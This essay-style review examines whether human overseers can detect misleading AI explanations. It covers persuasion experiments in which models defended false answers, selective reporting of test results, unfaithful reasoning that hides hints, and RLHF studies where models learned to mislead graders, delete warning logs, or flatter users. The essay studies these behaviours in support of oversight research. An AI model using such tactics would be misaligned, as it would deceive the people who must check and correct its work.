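Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually for about a minute each, and could change their answers. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to lie.

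The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer. Participants who received feedback learned the correct answer after every conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after a half-right record | Switched after a never-right record |
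|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant confident, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Without feedback, the adviser's track record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded as many people as one that had been right four times in a row. In the third experiment, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The never-right adviser succeeded 48% of the time and the always-right adviser 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that people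 this confident would switch at random less than 3% of the time.

With feedback, the never-right adviser's success fell to 21%, compared with 67% for the always-right one. People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out from outside the conversation when it was wrong, but even then they may not discount it enough. In the first experiment, participants rated the never-right adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still sided with it on 61% of the final questions, which were the ones they felt least sure about.

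The 67% is more troubling for oversight than the 48%. These participants had watched the adviser give four correct answers, and two thirds then gave up their own correct answer because it told them to. Feedback protects people from a model that is usually wrong, but it would confirm the good record of a misaligned model that did honest work on everything except one harmful change.

Feedback in these experiments was also immediate and always correct, whereas a reviewer who approves a faulty login change might learn of the fault months later, or never. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment still estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the never-right one, but their choices on the final question showed no sign of this.

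Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting a model and lose that trust when they see evidence of its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any track record. But a confirmed good record may also increase trust when people start out confident in their own answer, as the figures of 67% with feedback and 38% without it suggest.

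The third experiment also included the comparison that Fan and colleagues lacked, a group that received only a one-line message naming the AI's recommended answer. On the final question, where that answer was always wrong, 17% of this group switched to it, compared with 42% of participants who had a conversation with the AI. Part of the increase may come from the exchange itself, since the model can respond to each doubt in a conversation but not in a written explanation.

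### Mistake or intent

After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants why their adviser might have said incorrect things. Participants with the never-right adviser gave similar ratings to honest error (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead (5.9). They knew the adviser was often wrong but couldn't tell why. In the third experiment, people without feedback rated the never-right adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but this didn't make them less likely to follow it.

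Whether a model's mistakes are honest or deliberate affects what an overseer should do next. A model that makes honest mistakes in probability may still be reliable about history, and the overseer can check its work on probability more carefully. If the same mistakes were deliberate, the overseer would have reason to doubt everything the model had produced, and treating them as errors would probably lead to too mild a response.

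### Whether the truth has an advantage

The truth advantage is how much more often models win with true answers than with false ones. The larger it is, the more an overseer can learn from being persuaded. If models win equally often with both, being persuaded is evidence that the model argued well but not that its answer is true.

Explanations of correct answers may be more persuasive than explanations of wrong ones, because true claims usually have more evidence behind them and are easier to defend without contradiction. But a model that is free to invent evidence can choose whatever would be most convincing.

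Jones and colleagues found no advantage on final questions in the first two experiments, where participants were unsure. They then pooled 677 disagreements between participants and models in which the adviser's record could not have revealed the answer. Models won 81% of these when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. By the measure used earlier for approvals, a participant being persuaded multiplied the odds that the model was right by only about 1.14.

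The advantage grew with people's initial confidence. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about one percentage point among participants who began 50% confident and about 17 points among those who began 90% confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. The advantage also required a conversation, since people who saw only a one-line recommendation were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

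Confidence is unreliable protection, though. Participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

Part of the advantage may also come from models conceding. Across the experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but only once in 1,467 conversations where they defended the truth. When Jones and colleagues removed the conceded conversations from their pooled analysis, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained. All the concessions came from the older GPT-4.5. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage will last as models improve.

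Human advisers in the fourth experiment had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5. They won 65% of final disagreements when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The model's lead over people was therefore wider when both defended a falsehood, although the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Participants took an online quiz for a reward while Claude or a person tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, raising participants' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowering it when it argued for wrong ones. Its influence faded over repeated interactions, while the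 human persuaders' influence did not. This is more encouraging than the result of the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where a model's influence held steady from one conversation to the next without feedback.

In the largest test so far, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it in conversation. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The table shows how far average belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

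| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first five rows show no consistent truth advantage. This fits the results for unsure participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because everyone here had chosen a theory they were unsure about. An overseer judging work beyond their own ability is often unsure too.

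Arguing for the truth produced more large changes in belief, which averages may hide. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many people came to think that a false theory might be partly true, while a smaller number abandoned one almost completely. A small shift can be enough for an overseer who only has to be persuaded past the point of approval.

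Costello and colleagues believe that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a large volume of apparently factual evidence, which people can't check during a conversation. Each conversation in the first three studies contained about 35 claims. Making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and moved people less than Claude Opus 4.6, which did so 41% of the time. This is weak evidence because it covers so few models, but it suggests that an overseer who looks for outright falsehoods may miss much of the persuasion.

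After a second conversation that rebutted the first model's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. This doesn't establish that true claims persuade better than false ones, because the researchers also told participants that the first conversation had misled them. To use a correction like this, an overseer would first have to know that the explanation needed correcting.

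### Knowing the subject and knowing the answer

Self-rated expertise did not protect participants from persuasive wrong explanations. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they had initially answered more questions correctly. In the headline study, Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

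These were self-ratings, and few of the participants were real experts. Still, they suggest a difference between knowing a subject and knowing the answer to a particular question. People resisted persuasion when they were already sure of the right answer, and Fan and colleagues' participants told right answers from wrong ones when they could rely on what they knew. General familiarity with the field helped much less. But overseers who already know the answer hardly need the model's explanation.

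Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but a typical difference in this trait changed the result by only about four percentage points. Choosing more thoughtful reviewers would therefore help only a little.

### Models that follow instructions to deceive

One objection is that the models in these experiments misled people because researchers told them to. No ordinary overseer would give that instruction, so the results might seem to have little bearing on the explanations overseers actually read.

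The experiments measure whether models *can* defend wrong answers convincingly, which is what the second premise claims. The objection is correct that they don't measure whether a model would do so without being told, which is a matter for the third premise. A model may be able to argue for a false claim but not inclined to, as Costello and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

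GPT-5.2's behaviour is a good sign about its training but weak evidence about its ability, because a model that declines to argue for something may still be able to argue for it well.

The experiments may overestimate or underestimate how well a model could mislead a real overseer. Jones and colleagues excluded participants who looked anything up and did not pay for correct answers, whereas a code reviewer can run the code and has a reason to get it right. Jones and colleagues measured shifts in confidence of up to 48 points, far more than the ten or so they consider typical of comparable research, including a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues. They suggest that people may defer to a model more readily on factual puzzles than on politics. Fan and colleagues, like Danry and colleagues, filtered out weak explanations before participants saw them.

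However, the researchers assigned the answers that the models had to defend, and some were nearly indefensible. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubled in size every day, and the model had to claim that it would reach half of its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. GPT-4.5 gave up on that claim more than half the time. A model acting on its own aims could choose a falsehood that was easier to defend.

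Instructing standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half and left its arguments against them about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not make the case, and often argued against the theory instead. The instruction is an easy and useful safeguard for a company whose model follows instructions, but like any remedy, it depends heavily on what the model is inclined to do. A misaligned model could ignore the instruction, or follow it literally and mislead people with true statements.

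## Misleading by leaving things out

True statements can mislead an overseer when the explanation leaves out something important. Zhang and colleagues note that in experiments where one person argued for an answer and another judged it, many of the judges' errors arose because the person arguing obscured the relevant evidence.

A model can leave out evidence, such as a failed test. It can also leave out the real reason for its output and give a more acceptable one.

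### Three passes out of ten

Suppose a proposed code change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The project has ten tests. Each passes independently with probability 0.9 if the change is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. The model's explanation accurately lists three tests that passed.

An overseer might assume these three tests were chosen at random. A safe change passes three tests with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and an unsafe one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The passes are about eleven times as likely if the change is safe, so the overseer concludes that it is 92% likely to be safe.

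Suppose the model ran all ten tests and reported only three that passed. A safe change almost always passes at least three tests, but an unsafe change, which passes four on average, also does so 83% of the time. The report is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the change is safe as if it is unsafe, and the overseer should conclude that the change has about a 55% chance of being safe.

The explanation is word for word the same in both cases. The overseer goes wrong by misjudging how the model chose the three results. A full report would have prevented the mistake, because four passes and six failures are about 1,800 times as likely from an unsafe change as from a safe one.

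The table adds two more assumptions the overseer might make.

| What the overseer assumes | Chance of this report if safe | Chance of this report if unsafe | Conclusion: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ran three tests at random | 73% | 6% | 92% |
| The model ran ten and picked three passes | almost 100% | 83% | 55% |
| Either of the above, with even odds | 86% | 45% | 66% |
| The model ran ten and reported every pass | under 0.001% | 21% | 0.004% |

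In the third row, the overseer doesn't know how many tests the model ran. The resulting 66% is too generous to a model that picked its results and too harsh on an honest model that had time for only three tests. The last row gives a very different answer because the overseer assumes that the model would have reported any other passes.

### What silence should tell an overseer

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that leaving out bad news can be pointless. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, and who can stay silent but cannot lie.

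CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the argument as it applies to companies. The company with the best news discloses it, so investors infer that a silent company does not have the best news. The company with the second-best news then does better by disclosing too, and the same reasoning applies to the third, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*. Investors end up correctly assuming the worst about any company that stays silent.

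The same reasoning applies to the tests. A model whose change passed all ten would report all ten, so an overseer who sees only nine passes reported can infer that the tenth test failed. A model whose change passed nine therefore gains nothing by reporting eight. If a model reports three passes, the overseer should conclude that the other seven tests failed and reject the change.

This result depends on several conditions:

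- The overseer knows what evidence the model could have shown. If the model might have run only three tests, its silence about the others could be innocent. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people with bad news can then hide among people with no news.
- The model has room to report everything. If a description holds only three results, safe and unsafe changes may both fill it with passes.
- Reporting costs nothing. Otherwise silence may only mean that the evidence wasn't worth the cost of presenting it.
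- The model knows what the overseer wants. If it can't tell whether a fact will count for or against the change, it may leave the fact out to be safe.
- The overseer can verify what the model reports. A model that can invent a pass has no need to select one.
- The overseer is sceptical enough to act on the silence.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. A reviewer may know that a project has ten tests but probably won't know what other tests the model wrote and deleted, which files it read, or how many earlier versions of the change it abandoned. Explanations are useful because they are shorter than the work they describe, so they all leave out most of it. An overseer who assumed the worst about each omission would never approve anything.

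An overseer's leniency also affects how much a model can gain by hiding evidence. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) describes an agent who tests a product for a decision maker with a higher safety standard. The agent benefits from testing in private and choosing what to disclose only if the decision maker is already sufficiently inclined to keep the product. By this logic, a model gains most from selective reporting when its reviewers approve nearly everything.

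*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) proves that selected evidence can be more informative than a random sample if the evaluator expects the selection and the noise in the evidence has a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution. For example, if the overseer knows that the model is showing the best three of the ten test results, and one of those three is a failure, then at least eight of the ten tests failed.

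### How well people discount selected evidence

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, with 414 students playing a game much like the ten-tests example. A sender saw an urn's color, red or yellow, and the letters on some balls drawn from it, and could show a few of those balls to a receiver. Balls marked A made up 45% of a red urn and 10% of a yellow one. Senders earned more when the receiver thought the urn was probably red, while receivers earned more for accurate estimates. Senders could not lie about a ball, and everyone knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

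Most senders showed the best balls they had. Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. When they saw an A that was the only ball drawn, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they put it at 64%. Fifty draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so an A is almost no evidence of a red urn if the sender always shows the best ball. Not all senders did, but given how they behaved, receivers' estimates in the fifty-ball version were still about ten points too high on average.

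In the versions where senders could show three balls, estimates were about 5 points too high when there were ten balls to choose from, which could be chance, and 12 points too high when there were fifty. Selection misleads most when a bad case can easily produce good-looking evidence. A yellow urn produces at least three As in ten draws only 7% of the time, so three As are still strong evidence after selection. In fifty draws it produces them 89% of the time. The fifty-ball version is therefore the closer match to the example of the ten tests, where an unsafe change gets at least three passes 83% of the time.

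Receivers in the three-out-of-fifty version learned very little. The correlation between the colour of the urn and their estimates was 0.15, while an ideal receiver facing the same senders would have reached 0.39. That 0.39 was partly due to the scruples of about 17% of senders, who showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, although this lowered their earnings. If every sender had shown their best balls, an ideal receiver would have reached only 0.22. A misaligned model would probably not have these scruples.

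Requiring senders to show three balls would have made little difference, because they were already showing nearly as many as they could. By the same reasoning, a code review policy that required three test results would not stop a model from choosing which three to report.

These receivers also had advantages that overseers usually lack. They knew how many balls the sender could choose from, and after each of 30 rounds they learned the colour of the urn and saw every ball the sender had held. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that, in a simpler disclosure game, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one expected receivers to become more suspicious of anything left out, but receivers did not.

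### Interpreting facts the overseer already has

An overseer who can see all ten test results still has to decide what they mean, and a model can influence that decision too. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer a way to interpret facts the audience already knows, without adding new ones. Their central assumption is that people adopt whichever interpretation makes those facts most probable, given what they believed beforehand.

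In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the example, the truth is that one fixed rate governs all the companies, which gives the sixth a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investment says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to 80%.

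The false account also fits the record better. Under the true account, the chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. Under the persuader's account, it is 1/12, or 8.3% (1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes). An investor who hears both accounts and compares them by fit alone will choose the false one.

Suppose an overseer applies the same rule to the ten tests and can see that the first six failed and the last four passed. At face value, this record means the change is almost certainly unsafe. But the model explains that a misconfigured server made the first six tests fail regardless of the code. If so, only the four passes count, and the change is 96% likely to be safe. The record has a probability of about 34% under the model's explanation and 0.06% at face value, so an overseer who chose the explanation that best fit the record would accept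 the model's.

The explanation might be true, since test servers do break. But its fit with the evidence doesn't account for how often they break in this way. If that happened in one run out of a thousand, the explanation would have only about a 36% chance of being right. The overseer could also look at the server's logs or run the tests again.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a limit to this kind of persuasion. An interpretation that fits the facts very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts shouldn't change anyone's mind much. A persuader can't convince people that one successful free throw shows a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders have more room when the facts look random or contradict what people expected. More data may not protect people, since a longer record gives the persuader more places to claim that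 something changed.

Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily reveal the truth either. Each has an incentive to offer an interpretation that fits the data too closely, so the audience ends up believing roughly what it did before seeing the data.

The theory assumes that people can't think of interpretations themselves and don't allow for the persuader having chosen the story after seeing the results. Both assumptions fit an overseer without the relevant expertise better than an experienced engineer who has heard the story about the server before. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results stay qualitatively the same when the audience is more suspicious of biased persuaders.

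### Leaving out the model's real reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, ran an early experiment on explanations that hide what a model relies on. They asked 47 law students which facts a system should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the system to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

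Next, 41 of the students said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the system's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, which matched the system's predictions for 97% to 99% of defendants.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the system |
|---|---|
| The actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both preferred facts | 10% |
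| Explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| Explanation with both preferred facts but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but a gap between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be chance. The misleading explanations could match the system's predictions so well while giving the wrong reasons for them because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes did not prevent the effect.

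Six other students could explore the system through different explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but asking about race directly addresses what the misleading explanation left out.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) showed that explanations can also be designed to exploit what is known about their readers. Li and Yin trained a small model to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice and explanation, and it predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. Without changing the AI's recommendations, they then used the model to produce explanations that would push people towards decisions biased by sex, race or politics.

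People who saw these explanations made significantly more biased decisions in three of the four tasks, by at least one of two measures of fairness. They rated the explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones. When the researchers used the same technique to steer people toward correct decisions, accuracy rose in three tasks.

The explanations gave false weights to the factors behind the AI's advice, so this was not pure omission. But Li and Yin's study shows that a fairly crude model of the reader is enough to choose an effective explanation. An AI with information about its overseer's habits might do something similar by choosing among true reasons, though they did not test that.

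Even when nobody has designed an explanation to mislead, language models also leave out factors that influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). This pattern and similar biases cut the models' accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

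Later studies measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint in the question when that hint changed the model's answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

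At rates like these, a model's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint did not determine its answer. Suppose a hint determined half of a model's answers and the model mentioned it in a quarter of those cases. If the model did not mention the hint when explaining a particular answer, the chance that the hint had determined that answer would fall only from 50% to 43%.

### Sound but unfaithful, faithful but wrong

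A model that hides its real reason may still give a sound argument, as in the example of the factors of 91. Zhang and colleagues therefore set aside whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning and ask whether a user can check the explanation's content.

That works when the overseer is judging one answer, but less well when the overseer is judging the model, because the hidden reason will affect other answers. A model that called 91 composite because of a hint might also call 97, a prime, composite if given the same hint. The law students were deciding whether to deploy a system for future defendants, so they needed to know that it used race, however well the explanation matched its predictions.

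A faithful explanation can also be wrong. Suppose the model in the ten-tests example had run only three tests, believed the change was safe because they passed, and reported exactly that. An overseer who accepted the explanation would still be approving an unsafe change about one time in twelve. If any change would pass those three tests, the results would be no evidence of safety, even though the model had sincerely reported its reason. An overseer who didn't know the tests couldn't tell this from the explanation.

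## Why a model might come to mislead its overseer

The third premise is that training, or misaligned aims, could lead a model to defend wrong answers without being told to. In the *training route*, training rewards work that looks right, so the model learns whatever makes work look right. Nobody intends deception, and the model may be unaware that its explanations mislead. In the *strategic route*, a misaligned model chooses to mislead its overseer when doing so would serve its aims.

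An overseer can find a misleading habit by carefully checking a random sample of the model's ordinary work, because the habit will be spread through all of it. But a model that misleads strategically would behave well on the outputs it expected the overseer to check.

### Three rewards

RLHF involves three different rewards, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate as follows:

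- The *true reward* is what developers want, such as whether an answer is correct.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The *training reward* is the automatic stand-in for that person that RLHF optimises, because asking people about every output would cost too much.

Suppose a model can answer only half of a set of hard questions correctly. It can explain its answers plainly or in a polished style that people find more convincing.

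| | Plain explanations | Polished explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved | 40% | 65% |
| All answers approved (human reward) | 55% | 72.5% |
| Answers that are right (true reward) | 50% | 50% |
| Factor by which approval multiplies the odds | 1.75 | 1.23 |

A reward model trained on human approvals that favour polished explanations will score such explanations higher, so training with it moves the model towards producing them. The human reward rises by 17.5 points while the true reward doesn't change. The developers see approvals going up and may reasonably think the model is improving, but each approval has become weaker evidence of improvement.

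If the model could learn to answer better, training would reward that too, but not necessarily as much. Getting 90% of answers right with plain explanations would raise approval only to 67%.

Models can also exploit flaws in the training reward that people don't share, for instance by writing barely readable summaries that get high automatic scores. Wen and colleagues consider this less dangerous than exploiting flaws the reward has inherited from people, since people who see unreadable summaries will reject them.

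### The first direct test

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce this effect on real evaluators, using small models that are now old. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek Coder solved algorithm problems.

Researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward based on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

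Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. In all three runs, the outputs' correctness barely changed, but the judges approved them more often after training.

| Training reward | Change in all outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
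|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Overreliance therefore rose by about 24 points in reading and 18 in programming. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

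After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself, which reduced the kind of flaw that had protected some of Theta's users. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

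When Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward instead, the models misled people far less. This suggests that flaws in the training reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but hardly better than chance on these models. This may be because these models had no intention to deceive for the detector to find.

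### A reanalysis

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this experiment. It reproduced the training result for the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

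The code showed why: it cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the passage. The reading model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not tell when it had, so the reading model could learn little except how to sound right.

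Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They no longer saw *reward hacking*, by which they mean training reward rising while correctness falls.

This reversal doesn't establish that the missing text caused the original result. When they kept the new model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not come back. Something else they had changed must have been enough to stop it. Their definition of reward hacking also excludes a model whose training reward rose while its accuracy stayed flat, as in the worked example above, although an overseer should worry about such a model just as much.

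Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. Nobody has measured how often people would accept the 28% of answers that the repaired model still got wrong, and those answers might be very convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, or the reading model with the other reward. They found a milder version of the same fault in programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

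According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't consult long sources either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. (An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it omits the passage from the reading model's inputs too, so few readers would have noticed.)

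Both sides agree that optimising for human feedback rewards models for misleading people, and Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened in deployed systems optimised for user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where hired annotators give the ratings.

I think the reanalysis narrows the finding more than it overturns it. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators had the full passage, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the reading model had learned under unusual conditions, in which it could rarely find the truth and its grader could not recognise it. When both had the information they needed, correct answers earned more reward. Many training tasks today probably resemble the repaired version. Work beyond the overseer's ability resembles the original in one important respect, because the grader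 can't tell whether the answer is right.

### Graders who see part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of a system's behaviour. Their evaluators are otherwise close to ideal. They know their view is incomplete, and they rate what they see by its expected value, given what they believe probably happened. Training then favours the behaviour that the evaluators believe has the highest value.

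Suppose an agent is repairing a server and its evaluator sees only the log.

| What the agent does | True value | Value the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault, leaves harmless warnings in the log | 8 | 6 |
| Repairs the fault, spends an hour documenting it | 7 | 7 |
| Leaves the fault, deletes the warnings | 2 | 9 |

The first option is best, but RLHF favours the last, which the evaluator overestimates by 7. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. If the agent had no way to delete warnings, RLHF would favour an hour of documentation over the quicker repair. The evaluator would no longer underestimate the work, but the work would be worth less. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that whenever RLHF favours behaviour that is worth less than the best behaviour, the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

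The proof assumes unlimited data and training that finds the optimum, so it shows the direction in which a model is pushed, but not how far a real model would move.

One remedy is to delay the rating until the customer would know how the purchase turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see every product's features, while customers had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the rating came only after a model had simulated what the customer would find out after the purchase. An assistant can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but the later rating can also reflect the product itself, which the assistant can't change.

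Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other. In the table, *true utility* is −1 for buying something that did not meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
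| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both assistants right after the conversation, so a developer could not have told from those ratings which assistant was misleading people.

This experiment also avoids the main fault that Chandna and colleagues found, because the assistant always had the facts. In one example, training on immediate ratings led the assistant to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. However, these ratings came from a language model playing the customer, and the setting made exaggeration unusually easy to reward.

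Hindsight helps only with consequences that appear, or that a simulator can predict, before the rating. It would not reveal a flaw in the login system that nobody exploits for two years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

### Agreeing with the overseer's mistake

Overseers often reveal what they already believe. If a reviewer asks whether a bug is in the cache, a model could win approval by explaining why it is, even if the bug is elsewhere. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse a person's belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training makes it worse.

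In a standard idealisation, training increases reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where *r* is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. Sycophancy on a given question rises exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among responses that agree with a user's mistake than among responses that correct it.

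Because of the exponential, a few very highly rated responses can outweigh all the others. Suppose a model agrees with a reviewer's mistake 20% of the time before training. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Most agreeing responses earn 0, but one in twenty is so well written that it earns 4. Agreeing responses therefore earn 0.2 on average, so the reward appears to favour correction. With gentle training (β = 0.25), agreement falls to 17%, but it rises to 25% at β = 1 and to 84% at β = 2.

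Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each factual question in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The corrections received a higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers sampled more responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

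Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. If so, user feedback would be riskier than feedback from hired annotators, which would fit the distinction Chandna and colleagues draw.

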